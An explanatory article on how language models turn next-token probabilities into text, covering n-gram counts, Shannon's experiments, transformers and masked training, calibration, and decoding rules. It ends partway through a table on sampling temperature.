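# How language models generate fluent text, and what limits the method imposes

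## Language models as next-word predictors: the background

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the beginning of a sentence, it returns a probability for each word that could come next. Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write by repeating this operation. A surrounding program picks a next word from the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This process produces essays, computer code and mathematical proofs, but also dull repetition, invented references and confident mistakes. Researchers disagree about how much these faults come from the word-by-word procedure and how much from the training, the data or the later adjustments that turn a text predictor into an assistant.

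### What the model computes

*N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a chapter of a textbook on language processing, begins with the unfinished sentence "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully". Most readers would expect "blue", "green" or "clear" next, not "refrigerator". A language model expresses such expectations as numbers. It takes a stretch of text, the *prompt*, and produces a *probability distribution* over a fixed list, the *vocabulary*. The distribution gives each entry a number that is zero or greater, and the numbers add up to 1.

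The entries in the list are *tokens*, the units a model reads and writes. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Splitting words lets a finite list cover any text, because a surname that never appeared in the training text can still be broken into shorter pieces that did, down to single letters. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) uses a small open model, OLMo 2 1B, whose vocabulary holds 100,278 tokens. On ordinary web text, its tokens average 4.79 characters each. Each time it runs, the model returns about a hundred thousand probabilities, and since they must sum to 1, almost all of them are tiny.

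Predicting one token looks like a much smaller job than producing a whole text. An identity from probability theory, the *chain rule*, connects the two. For a text of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ:

P(x₁…xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁…xₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". The probability of the whole text equals the probability of its first token, times the probability of its second token given the first, and so on to the end. This rule is exact and holds for every distribution over texts.

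Suppose a source produces only three texts: "red sky" half the time, "red rose" 30% of the time and "blue sky" 20% of the time. A machine could imitate the source by drawing a whole text from this list. It could also draw one word at a time. The first word is "red" with probability 0.8, the total for the two texts that start with "red", or "blue" with probability 0.2. After "red", the machine draws "sky" with probability 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 or "rose" with probability 0.375. "Red sky" then comes up with probability 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5, the same as in the source. With a special token to mark the end, this method works for texts of any length.

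By the chain rule of probability, a model that writes one token at a time can in principle produce any text, or any mixture of texts. Such models are called *autoregressive* because each token depends on all the tokens before it. But the chain rule requires the right probabilities at every step, and the right probability for the next token can depend on everything already written and everything that might sensibly follow. The rule shows that these probabilities exist, but not how to find them.

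### A model small enough to write out

The simplest way to find them is to count. An *n-gram* is a run of n words, and an n-gram model estimates the next word from the previous n−1 words, ignoring anything earlier. A *bigram* model looks back one word. To get the probability of "capital" after "the", it divides the number of times "the capital" occurs in the training text by the number of times "the" occurs. Take a training text of three sentences, all true:

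- Paris is the capital of France.
- Rome is the capital of Italy.
- Calais is in the north of France.

| Current word | Next words, with counts | Next-word probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| is | the 2, in 1 | the 0.67, in 0.33 |
| in | the 1 | the 1.00 |
| the | capital 2, north 1 | capital 0.67, north 0.33 |
| capital | of 2 | of 1.00 |
| north | of 1 | of 1.00 |
| of | France 2, Italy 1 | France 0.67, Italy 0.33 |

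If this model starts from the prompt "Rome is the" and picks the most probable next word three times, it adds "capital", then "of", then "France". Picking the most probable word is the simplest of several *decoding* rules for choosing a token. The output, "Rome is the capital of France", is grammatical but false, even though every sentence in the training text is true and every pair of neighbouring words in the output occurs there.

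Choosing at random according to the probabilities would not help much. Only four three-word continuations are possible, and multiplying the probabilities at each step gives "capital of France" 4/9, "capital of Italy" (the true one) 2/9, "north of France" 2/9 and "north of Italy" 1/9. The error arises because the words the model uses to predict the country no longer include "Rome". With the same step-by-step procedure, a model that used the previous five words would find one match for "Rome is the capital of" in the training text and would correctly give "Italy" a probability of 1.

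Word counts from real text capture facts about the world as well as grammar. Jurafsky and Martin tabulate word pairs from 9,332 sentences that people addressed to a restaurant-advice system in Berkeley, California. The likely words after "to" are verbs, which reflects English grammar. After "want", the word "chinese" is about six times as probable as "english" (0.0065 against 0.0011), which reflects what people in Berkeley wanted to eat. A model built from these counts learns both patterns without being given either as a rule, because both help predict the next word.

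### Scoring predictions

The standard penalty for a prediction is the *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In the sentence about Rome, "Italy" follows "of", and the bigram model gives it a probability of 1/3. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is −log₂(1/3) ≈ 1.58 bits. The loss is zero if the model gave the correct token a probability of 1, one bit if it gave 1/2, and infinite if it gave 0. Infinite loss is a problem for models based on counts, because acceptable word pairs are often missing from the training text. Builders of n-gram models deal with it by *smoothing*, which shifts a little probability from the pairs that occurred to the pairs that did not.

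*Perplexity* is 2 raised to the power of the average log loss per token, measured in bits. For the words "capital of Italy" after "Rome is the", the model's probabilities are 2/3, 1 and 1/3. The losses are 0.58, 0 and 1.58 bits, the average is 0.72, and the perplexity is 2^0.72 = 1.65. Roughly, the model is as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among 1.65 equally likely words. Jurafsky and Martin report that perplexity fell as models used more context, in a test with 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* for training and 1.5 million others for testing. A model using only the frequencies of single words had a perplexity of 962. Looking back one word reduced it to 170, and looking back two words reduced it to 109.

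Both scores measure how well a model predicts a particular text. "Italy" counts as the correct answer above because the sentence contains it. If the sentence had wrongly said "Spain", a model would have scored better by predicting "Spain". Jurafsky and Martin also warn that lower perplexity does not guarantee better results in applications such as speech recognition or translation, although the two usually improve together.

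### From Shannon to GPT-3

The mathematics of next-word prediction predates computers. In 1913 the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov classified 20,000 letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* as vowels or consonants, and calculated how the previous one or two letters affect the chance that the next is a vowel. Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) applied the idea to generating English. Letters drawn with equal probability produced strings like "XFOML". When each letter depended on the two before it, the output included near-words such as "PONDENOME" and "DEMONSTURES". When each word depended on the one before, the output included "the head and in frontal attack on an English writer", which is almost grammatical.

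Shannon generated text from word-pair statistics by hand, without a table of word pairs. He opened a book at random and copied down a word, then opened it at another page, read until he found that word, and copied the word after it. He then repeated the search with the new word. He observed that his samples were coherent over about twice the distance that the statistics used to make them covered. He went no further because the next stage would have taken an enormous amount of work.

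Three years later, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, Shannon used a person as the predictor. The subject guessed an unfamiliar passage letter by letter, was told the right letter after each miss, and got 89 of 129 right. Most errors fell at the beginnings of words and syllables, where more continuations were possible. In a second version, the subject kept guessing each character until it was right, and the first guess was right for 79 of 102 characters.

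Shannon used such results to estimate the *entropy* of English, the average information per letter, measured as the number of binary digits that the most efficient code would need. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, the entropy would be about 4.75 bits. He estimated it at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits for a reader who knows the previous 100 letters. He drew most of his samples from a single biography of Thomas Jefferson and acknowledged considerable sampling error, but the difference between 4.75 bits and his estimate is far too large to be explained by that error.

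Claude Shannon linked prediction to compression. If two people guessed identically, one could send the other only the letters they both got wrong, and the receiver could rebuild the passage. Better guesses would shorten the message. Log loss in bits is the length of that message, token by token, so training a model to reduce log loss amounts to training it to compress text.

From 1956 the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that n-gram models could never fully account for a speaker's grammatical knowledge, and many linguists ignored statistical work for decades. Engineers revived it in the 1970s for speech recognition, chiefly Fred Jelinek's group at IBM and James Baker at Carnegie Mellon University. Jelinek's group coined the terms "language model" and "perplexity".

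The models also produced nonsense when their window was short and started to copy their training text when it was long. Shakespeare's works contain 884,647 words drawn from a vocabulary of 29,066. That vocabulary allows 844 million different word pairs and about 7 × 10¹⁷ sequences of four words, so nearly all possible sequences never appear in his works. When Jurafsky and Martin generated text from a four-word model of Shakespeare, one of the sentences was "It cannot be but so", which is word for word from *King John*. After "It cannot be", the model had only six words to choose from.

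Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003), in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, replaced the table of counts with a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers (its *parameters*) that training tunes to reduce the log loss. A full table for ten-word sequences over a vocabulary of 100,000 words would need about 10⁵⁰ entries. Their network instead stored a list of 30 to 100 numbers for each word and calculated the next-word probabilities from the lists of the preceding few words. Words used in similar ways acquire similar lists, so training on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" also raises the network's probability for "A dog was running in a room". With a table of counts, the first sentence would have almost no effect on the probability of the second.

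Bengio and colleagues tested the network, averaged with a conventional three-word model, on two collections of text. On the Brown corpus, about 1.2 million words of varied English, it reached a perplexity of 252, compared with 312 for the best n-gram model. On a much larger set of Associated Press news, the margin was narrower, 109 against 117, and training took three weeks on 40 processors. Unlike the n-gram models, the network also improved on the Brown corpus when given four previous words instead of two.

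Early next-word predictors used only a handful of preceding words. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the *transformer*, a neural network that can draw directly on every earlier token in the prompt when processing each token. OpenAI then trained transformers on next-word prediction at growing scale. GPT-2, released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and could stay on topic for several paragraphs. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion and could often translate a sentence or answer a question after being given a few examples in the prompt, with no further training for the task.

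A longer context helps because English has structure at long range. Scheibner and colleagues ran a version of Shannon's guessing game on four transformer models, using tokens instead of letters and the models' probabilities instead of guesses. On web text, the predictions kept improving as the context grew to around 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. On poetry, where the next token was harder to predict throughout, they did seem to level off. The team trained one of the four models itself and found that its short-range predictions came close to their final quality early in training, while its long-range predictions improved slowly. A table of counts could not have captured those long-range regularities, because almost no passage of that length occurs twice.

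### Pretraining and post-training

The original GPT-3 had only been through *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict tokens across an enormous amount of text. Models such as GPT-3 predict the next token, while others learn by *masked prediction*, filling in hidden tokens from the text on both sides. The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a public dataset of the kind used for pretraining, contains text from more than 365 million internet documents. A model with only this training continues text, so if a user types a question about the capital of Italy, it may answer "Rome", or it may add a second question about the capital of Spain, since many web pages are quizzes.

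Developers turn such a model into an assistant by *post-training* it, which means training it further on examples of good replies, on people's ratings of its answers, or on problems whose answers a program can check. Jiang (2026), in the Argonne National Laboratory lecture *Introduction to Large Language Models*, describes the same stages but uses the older label "fine-tuning" for the later one. A post-trained model still generates text the same way. It takes a prompt and produces a distribution over the vocabulary, and a program picks a token and adds it to the text.

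Post-training changes what a model's probabilities mean. A pretrained model's 0.67 for "France" estimates how often that word would come next in text like its training data. After post-training, the probability also reflects which replies the developers' examples and ratings favoured, and it need not match how often the word comes next in anyone's writing. When a chatbot states something false, the error may have come from pretraining or post-training.

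## Training a model to predict masked words or next words

Pretraining needs no human labelling, because the text already contains the answers. A program hides a token, the model assigns probabilities to the tokens that might stand there, and its score depends on the probability it gave the hidden token. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) treats the two forms of this exercise, next-token prediction and masked prediction, as variants of one task. Transformers can learn from either.

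### One sentence through a transformer

In this example, each word of "Rome is the capital of Italy" is one token. The bigram model failed on this sentence because it could not use "Rome" when predicting the country, but a transformer can. The steps below follow *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the first transformer, built for translation. Chatbots use the half of that design that writes the output. Newer versions change many details but keep the order of the steps.

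The program first replaces each token with a list of numbers, its *embedding*, much as the network of Bengio and colleagues did. In the original transformer, each list held 512 numbers. The next step adds up information from several tokens, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so "dog bites man" would be no different from "man bites dog". To mark the order, Vaswani and colleagues added a second list to each embedding, made of sine and cosine values that differ at every position.

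Next comes *attention*, which moves information between positions. From each token's list the network calculates three shorter ones: a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. To process "of", it multiplies the query of "of" with the key of each token, number by number, and adds up the products. The result is a score, which is high where query and key match. A function called *softmax* turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total. With invented scores, the result might look like this:

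| | Rome | is | the | capital | of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Weight | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.08 |

The network then adds up the value lists in these proportions. The position of "of" now carries information that comes mostly from "Rome" and "capital". For all tokens at once, the calculation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values in rows, and d is the length of a query, 64 in the original. Dividing by √64 = 8 keeps the scores moderate. Without it, a sum of 64 products can grow so large that softmax puts nearly all the weight on one token, and training then has almost no slope to follow. Vaswani and colleagues ran eight such calculations side by side, called *heads*, each with its own queries, keys and values. Different heads learned different jobs, and many seemed to track the grammar of the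 sentence.

A *feed-forward* step then works on each position separately. It expands the 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero and shrinks the result back to 512. Attention and the feed-forward step each add their output to their input, which preserves earlier information. The original network applied these two steps six times, with different parameters each time.

The network turns the final list at "of" into one score, called a *logit*, for every entry in the vocabulary. A last softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. If the vocabulary held only "Italy", "France" and "Spain", with logits 2, 1 and 0, the softmax would raise e to each logit, giving 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divide each result by their sum, giving probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Finite logits never give a probability of exactly zero, so a transformer avoids the infinite losses that forced the builders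 of n-gram models to smooth their counts.

### The causal mask

The network does all this at every position at the same time. In training, the input already contains "Italy", so the position of "of" could copy its answer from the position to its right. The *causal mask* prevents this. In the notation of *Introduction to Transformers* (2023), the mask adds zero to the attention scores for the token itself and all earlier tokens, and minus infinity to the scores for later tokens, before the softmax. Since e to the power of minus infinity is zero, later tokens get no weight.

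| Tokens in use | Token to predict |
|---|---|
| Rome | is |
| Rome is | the |
| Rome is the | capital |
| Rome is the capital | of |
| Rome is the capital of | Italy |

One pass over six tokens thus gives five predictions, each with its own log loss, and a document of 10,000 tokens gives 9,999. Without the mask, the training program would have to run the network separately on each shortened copy of the text. The program averages the losses, calculates which direction to move each parameter to lower the average, and moves all the parameters slightly in those directions. It repeats this procedure, called *gradient descent*, over all the training text.

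Recurrent networks, the transformer's main predecessors, also made a prediction at every position. But they had to finish processing one position before starting the next, which left much of the power of parallel processors unused. The larger transformer of Vaswani and colleagues trained for 3.5 days on eight graphics processors and beat the best published English-to-German translation results.

Masked training of this kind may also lead a model to prepare information for tokens much further on, even though it outputs one token at a time. The numbers that the network calculates at "Rome" help predict "is", but through attention they also help predict "Italy" five tokens later. When the prediction of "Italy" is wrong, gradient descent changes the calculation at "Rome" too. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin and colleagues (2026) traced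 how internal patterns that do not help predict the immediate next token arise in OthelloGPT, a transformer that learned from move sequences of the board game Othello and came to represent the state of the board. In a pretrained language model, they found that the patterns with unusually strong or weak influence on later tokens tended to concern formal material such as code.

### Masked prediction in BERT

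Next-token prediction uses only the words to the left of the gap, although the words to the right are often informative. The best-known alternative is BERT, a Google model introduced by Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018). They wanted a transformer that used both sides at every layer, but removing the causal mask lets the network see the word it is supposed to predict. If that word is "capital", for example, the neighbouring position of "the" takes in information from "capital" in the first layer, and the position of "capital" gets it back from "the" in the second.

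Devlin and colleagues trained a network to predict words that are usually hidden from its input. Their program picks 15% of the tokens at random, replaces 80% of those with a special mask token and 10% with a random token, and leaves the last 10% unchanged. If it picks "hairy" in the sentence "my dog is hairy", the network usually receives "my dog is [MASK]", sometimes "my dog is apple" and sometimes the original sentence. In each case the loss depends on the probability the network gives to "hairy". The mask token never appears when the model is in use, so a network trained to predict only masked tokens might handle ordinary words badly. With the mixture, any visible word may be wrong or may be a target, so the network has to compute something useful for every word.

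On the sentence about Rome, the two forms of training set different problems:

| Hidden token | Next-token prediction works from | Masked prediction works from |
|---|---|---|
| Rome | nothing | ___ is the capital of Italy |
| capital | Rome is the | Rome is the ___ of Italy |
| Italy | Rome is the capital of | Rome is the capital of ___ |

After "Rome is the", the words "largest", "oldest" and "home" are as plausible as "capital". When the model also sees "of Italy" on the right, "capital" is the most plausible. The prediction problem is the same in both columns only for the last token, which has no words to its right.

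Devlin and colleagues tested how much this matters by training two networks of the same size on the same data, one to predict masked words and the other to predict the next word from left to right, and then adapting both to five labelling tasks. The masked model scored higher on all five. It scored 87.9 against 77.8 at finding the answer to a question in a passage, and 86.5 against 77.5 at judging whether two news sentences mean the same thing. On the other three tasks it led by between 0.5 and 1.8 points. Adding a layer that read in both directions on top of the left-to-right model raised its question-answering score to 84.9, still below the masked model's 87.9.

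These networks had about 110 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and each task gave them a finished text to label. The result is good evidence that two-sided context helps with reading, but not that it helps with writing, where the words to the right don't exist yet. Masked training is also less efficient, because the model predicts only 15% of the tokens, while a left-to-right model predicts all of them. Devlin and colleagues found that masked training converged slightly more slowly but overtook left-to-right training almost immediately on the task where they tracked both.

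### Why a masked model does not continue a prompt

The prompt "Rome is the" contains no blank for BERT to fill. A user can add one at the end, but then no text follows it. For a long continuation, the user must add hundreds of blanks and decide how many in advance. A short prompt followed by a long row of blanks is unlike BERT's training examples, in which about 85% of the text around any blank was intact.

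A masked model predicts each blank from the visible text alone, so it can produce wrong combinations when it fills several blanks at once. The source described earlier produces "red sky" half the time, "red rose" 30% of the time and "blue sky" 20% of the time. With both words hidden, a perfect masked model gives "red" 0.8 and "blue" 0.2 for the first blank, and "sky" 0.7 and "rose" 0.3 for the second. Each probability is correct, but filling both blanks at once yields "blue rose" with probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, and the source never produces that text. A next-token model avoids this error because it predicts the second word given the first. A masked model can do the same by filling one blank and running again, which is the idea behind models that write by repeated unmasking.

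*Span infilling* draws on both masked-word and next-word prediction. A program cuts a run of tokens out of a document and moves it to the end. The model receives the text before the gap, the text after it, and a marker, then has to write the missing run. The training is ordinary next-token prediction with a causal mask, but the model learns to use context on both sides of the gap. Code editors use these models to complete a line in the middle of a file, using the code above and below the cursor.

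### Teacher forcing

During next-token training, the model predicts each token from the true preceding text, regardless of its earlier predictions. If the text begins "Rome is" and the model gives "has" a high probability after "Rome", the loss at that position rises, but the model still predicts the next token from "Rome is". Researchers call this *teacher forcing*. Because the true tokens are all available in advance, the network can process every position in one pass, with a causal mask that prevents each position from using later tokens.

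Continuing from the document's words during training also keeps the answers meaningful, because the corpus contains the right next word only for texts that people wrote. If training continued from the model's own choice, "Rome has", the document's next word, "the", would be a poor continuation, and the loss would penalise the model for predicting a sensible "a".

Teacher forcing makes training differ from use. *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026) explains that pretraining estimates next-token probabilities given histories from the corpus, while generation repeatedly samples from those probabilities and feeds the results back in. A model in use may therefore have to continue its own text, a kind it never trained on. A later section covers the evidence on how much damage this does, and the separate problem of tasks that teacher forcing fails to teach at all. Post-training that scores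 a model's own finished answers does not rely on teacher forcing, so the concern applies most directly to models that have only been pretrained.

### Why log loss favours true frequencies

Suppose that in the training text a certain kind of passage continues with "blue" 70% of the time and "grey" 30% of the time. A model gives "blue" the probability q and "grey" 1 − q. Its average log loss is

L(q) = −0.7 log₂ q − 0.3 log₂(1 − q)

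| Probability given to "blue" | Average loss in bits |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.000 |
| 0.70 | 0.881 |
| 0.90 | 1.103 |
| 0.99 | 2.003 |

The slope of L is zero where 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.7, so the loss is lowest when the model's probability for "blue" matches its true frequency. A model that puts 99% on "blue" has a higher average loss, because its loss is small 70% of the time but 6.64 bits whenever "grey" comes up. A score that counted only right and wrong guesses would not penalize this overconfidence, since "blue" would be the best guess at any probability above one half.

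Even the best possible model has an average loss of 0.881 bits here, because the source itself is uncertain. This minimum is the entropy of the source. Any loss above it is the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. Training can reduce the divergence, which is 0.222 bits at q = 0.9, but not the entropy.

This is why pretrained models tend to be *calibrated*, meaning that claims they give a 70% probability turn out true about 70% of the time. Exact passages almost never recur, so a model cannot learn a frequency for each one, and no real training run reaches the lowest possible loss. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore assume only that pretraining does not miss easy ways to reduce loss. For example, if a model is right on only 60% of the questions where it is 70% confident, lowering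 its confidence to 60% on just those questions would reduce its loss (from 1.004 to 0.971 bits in the two-outcome case).

The argument covers single tokens fairly directly. It is less clear why it should cover whole answers, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues sampled several answers to each question, grouped those that meant the same, and compared the share of samples in the largest group with how often that answer was correct. They used models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and four sets of questions. Pretrained models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but post-trained models and models that wrote out their reasoning before answering were not. The researchers propose that a model can adjust the probability of a whole answer only if it can predict from the start which answer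 it will reach, which long reasoning makes difficult. They prove one of the three steps in this explanation fully and give weaker results for the other two, so much of the support for it comes from the experiments.

Post-training optimizes for goals other than log loss on ordinary text, which worsens calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that this happens even when accuracy improves. The chat format may be part of the cause, since post-trained models are more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that chat models often open with a word such as "Certainly", which makes the first token's probability a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

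Calibration is also relative to the text, so high probability means "typical, not correct" (*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, 2026). If 60% of the documents that discuss a popular myth repeat it as fact, the calibrated probability for the myth is 0.6.

### What the objective makes a model learn

Grammar and habit are enough to predict most tokens, but some require much more. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) argues that very good next-token prediction requires some sort of understanding, using the example of a line from a geometry proof with one symbol missing. From the line alone, a mathematician can tell that the symbol names a point, but not which point. Someone who knows geometry and has read the previous page can be almost certain which point it is.

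That holds for a system that gets such tokens right, but getting them right lowers the training loss only slightly. Suppose one token in a thousand needs geometry, and a model gives it a probability of 1/8 where near certainty was possible. The loss on that token is about 3 bits higher, which raises the average loss by 0.003 bits per token. A model with few parameters or little training text lowers its loss more by improving its grammar. This fits Scheibner and colleagues' observation that short-range predictions come close to their final quality early in training, while long-range ones improve slowly.

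Much of what a model learns is never stated outright in the text. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) assumes that each document has a hidden context that shapes its wording. If a scene takes place in a bar, a sentence about ordering will probably end with a drink. A model that uses only the last few words doesn't have that setting, so "three course menu" becomes a reasonable guess. To predict well, a model has to infer the setting from earlier words and keep using it. But if two situations always lead to the same kinds of text, telling them apart does not lower the loss, so the objective does not train a model to do so.

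### A proof about longer passages

Log loss scores a model's predictions one token at a time, but readers judge whole passages. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, prove that, under certain assumptions, a model that predicts single tokens well also generates longer passages that cannot be told apart from real text.

A *distinguisher* is a program that reads the beginning of a document and the next k tokens and outputs 0 or 1. It might check grammar, or whether a calculation is correct. Its *advantage* is the difference between how often it outputs 1 for the model's continuations and how often it does so for real ones. A distinguisher that checks grammar across four or more words easily separates the output of a three-word n-gram model from English, even though every three-word run in that output looks normal.

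The proof turns any such test into a better predictor. Suppose a distinguisher flags 30% of the model's ten-token continuations and 10% of the real ones, an advantage of 0.2. The correction multiplies the probability of every flagged continuation by e^(−0.2), about 0.82, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Cao and Vempala show that this lowers the loss per token, measured with natural logarithms, by at least the square of the advantage divided by 4k, where k is the continuation's length in tokens. In this example, that is 0.2²/40 = 0.001. They also show that a network modestly larger than the original can carry out the correction.

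Suppose we train a network of one size to the lowest loss that size allows, and then do the same with a slightly larger one. If the larger network fails to improve by the required amount, no distinguisher of the given size has that advantage against the smaller network, because the larger one could otherwise have made the correction. Nobody has to identify a distinguisher for this to hold. The loss cannot keep falling by a fixed amount forever, so drops that large can happen at only a limited number of sizes. If the starting size is picked at random from a wide enough range, two training runs are enough to find a network that passes this test with a probability of at least 90%.

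Several of the theorem's assumptions are strong. It applies to recurrent networks, not transformers, and requires training to reach the lowest possible loss at each network size, which gradient descent does not guarantee. It also does not establish how much training text that would take. The distinguisher reads k tokens that follow the beginning of a real document, so the guarantee does not cover a model that has already written thousands of tokens of its own. Most importantly, the network's running time can grow exponentially with k, although its size grows only moderately.

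Cao and Vempala argue that some extra computation is unavoidable. Consider the prompt "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". An author can easily write such a sentence by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. A next-token model gets the product first and has to factor it, and for large enough numbers no fast method is known for ordinary computers. A distinguisher only has to multiply the proposed factors. By the chain rule, predicting every token is statistically equivalent to writing the whole document, but it can take vastly more computation.

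### What the text leaves out

Corielli (2026) argues in *The Need for an External Observer* that a model could mislead even if it matched the distribution of text perfectly. The paper gives a mathematical version of an objection from *When Is Next-Token Prediction Useful?*, a companion paper of the same year. People choose their words based on facts, intentions and circumstances that they often don't write down, so a model that predicts from text alone has to average over all the circumstances that fit the words so far.

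Corielli's example uses two sources that write only 0s and 1s, one strictly alternating and the other tossing a fair coin for every digit. The predictor sees the digits but is never told which source is writing them. In a simple version, where both sources are equally likely and never swap, the digits 0, 1, 0 are four times as likely to come from the alternating source, so a perfect predictor gives that source a weight of 0.8. Its probability for a 1 next is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If the coin is in fact writing, the true probability is 0.5. More parameters or better training would not help, because 0.9 is the best possible prediction from the digits alone.

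A calibrated model can still be overconfident in this way. Across all sequences that begin 0, 1, 0, the next digit is 1 in exactly 90% of cases. The model is overconfident on the fifth of these sequences that come from the coin, and nothing in the text distinguishes them from the rest. This is also consistent with Cao and Vempala's theorem, which guarantees a match with the training text, whereas Corielli's point is that such a match may not be enough.

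The gap matters less the more the earlier text reveals about the circumstances, and it disappears when the text reveals them fully. A long document usually shows whether it is a joke, a contract or a school essay, which is one reason longer context keeps improving predictions. It rarely shows whether the writer checked a figure. Corielli's model shows that the gap can exist but not how large it is for any real language model, and Corielli took no measurements.

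Outside evidence can narrow the gap. Corielli represents a retrieved document, a tool's output or a human check as a signal that names the true source with a certain reliability. When the signal contradicts the text, it outweighs the text only if its reliability exceeds the weight that the text gave to the wrong source, which is 0.8 in the example. A signal that is right 90% of the time lowers the prediction from 0.9 to about 0.65, still above the true 0.5. Even this partial correction assumes that the model has learned to treat such signals as evidence. Plain text prediction teaches that only where the training documents contain something similar.

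## How predictions become a continuation, one token at a time

The program that turns a network's scores into text runs a short loop:

```
text = prompt
repeat
    logits = model(text)        (one score per vocabulary entry)
    token  = choose(logits)     (the decoding rule)
    text   = text + token
until token is the stop token or text reaches the length limit
```

The same text produces the same logits, apart from rounding differences, so two different answers to one question normally come from a random draw in the "choose" step. Occasionally they come from rounding. Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023) point out in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* that two runs can produce quite different text after rounding changes a single token, even when both always take the top-scoring token.

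The stop token is an ordinary vocabulary entry. Training documents end with it, so the model learns to predict where a text should finish. The program sets the length limit, and a reply that reaches it is cut off. This is common in small models that write at length. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, gave open models 1,024 tokens to answer each multiple-choice exam question, and OLMo-3 7B reached the limit in 47% of its replies at an ordinary setting.

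The loop only adds tokens. A model can write "no, that's wrong" and try again, as reasoning models often do, but the wrong tokens stay in the input for every later prediction.

### A chat is one document

A chat works the same way, although it looks like an exchange of messages. The chat program writes the whole conversation out as a single text, with markers showing where the developer's instructions, the user's turn, and the assistant's turn begin. The text ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there until it produces the marker that closes it. When the user replies, the program adds the new message to the end and runs the model on the entire text, including the model's earlier answer.

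Developers fix this layout for each model in a *chat template*. La Rosa notes that the Llama template also includes the current date in the opening section, so asking the same question on two different days produces slightly different prompts. Only the markers indicate who wrote each part of the text. A program can insert words the model never produced into the assistant's turn, and the model will continue from them as it would from its own.

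### Storing earlier work

If the network reprocessed the whole text for each new token, it would repeat nearly all of its work. For a 500-token reply to a 1,000-token prompt, it would process 1,000 positions to get the first token, 1,001 to get the second, and so on up to 1,499 for the last, or 624,750 in total.

The causal mask makes most of this work unnecessary. A new token changes nothing at the earlier positions, so their keys and values stay the same. The program stores these in memory, in the *KV cache*, and runs the network only on the newest token, which needs nothing else from the earlier positions. The total falls to 1,499 positions. A model that reads in both directions, like BERT, could not use this shortcut, because each new token would change the calculation for every earlier one.

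The cache grows with the text, and the hardware still has to read all of the model's parameters from memory for every token. Chen and colleagues explain that this reading, more than the arithmetic, limits the speed of large models. They tested DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on sixteen of Google's TPU v4 chips. It took 14.1 milliseconds per token, or about 71 tokens a second.

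### Taking the likeliest token

*Greedy decoding* takes the most probable token at every step, but the result may not be the most probable text. Suppose that after "She moved to", a model gives "the" a probability of 0.6 and "San" 0.4. Many nouns can follow "the", so even the most probable, "city", gets only 0.4. After "San", the model gives "Francisco" 0.9. Greedy decoding starts with "the" and produces "the city", which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, even though "San Francisco" has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

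*Beam search* delays the decision by keeping a fixed number of partial texts. At each step, it extends each of them by every possible token, multiplies the probabilities and keeps the most probable few. With a width of two, it keeps both "the" and "San" after the first step, and "San Francisco" has the highest probability after the second. It can still miss the most probable text if that text begins with a token that ranks too low to stay in the beam. It also takes more computation, since the model has to run on every partial text.

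Both rules look for a text of high probability, which suits a task with one right output. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) showed that on open-ended prompts they tend to produce bland, repetitive writing. Chatbots therefore usually *sample*, drawing the next token at random according to the model's probabilities. Sampling from the unaltered probabilities gives "San Francisco" 36% of the time and "the city" 24%. By the chain rule, each whole text then appears with exactly the probability the model assigns to it.

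### Temperature

Most systems alter the probabilities before they draw. The commonest adjustment is *temperature*, a number T by which the program divides every logit before the softmax. Take a vocabulary of five tokens and the prompt "For breakfast he ate", with logits of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0:

| Token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| toast | 4 | 86.5% | 63.6% | 42.9% |
| eggs | 3 | 11.7% | 23.4% | 26.0% |
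| fruit | 2 | 1.6% | 8.6% | 15.8% |
| soup | 1 | 0.2% | 3.2% | 9.6% |
| gravel | 0 | 0.03% | 1.2% | 5.8% |

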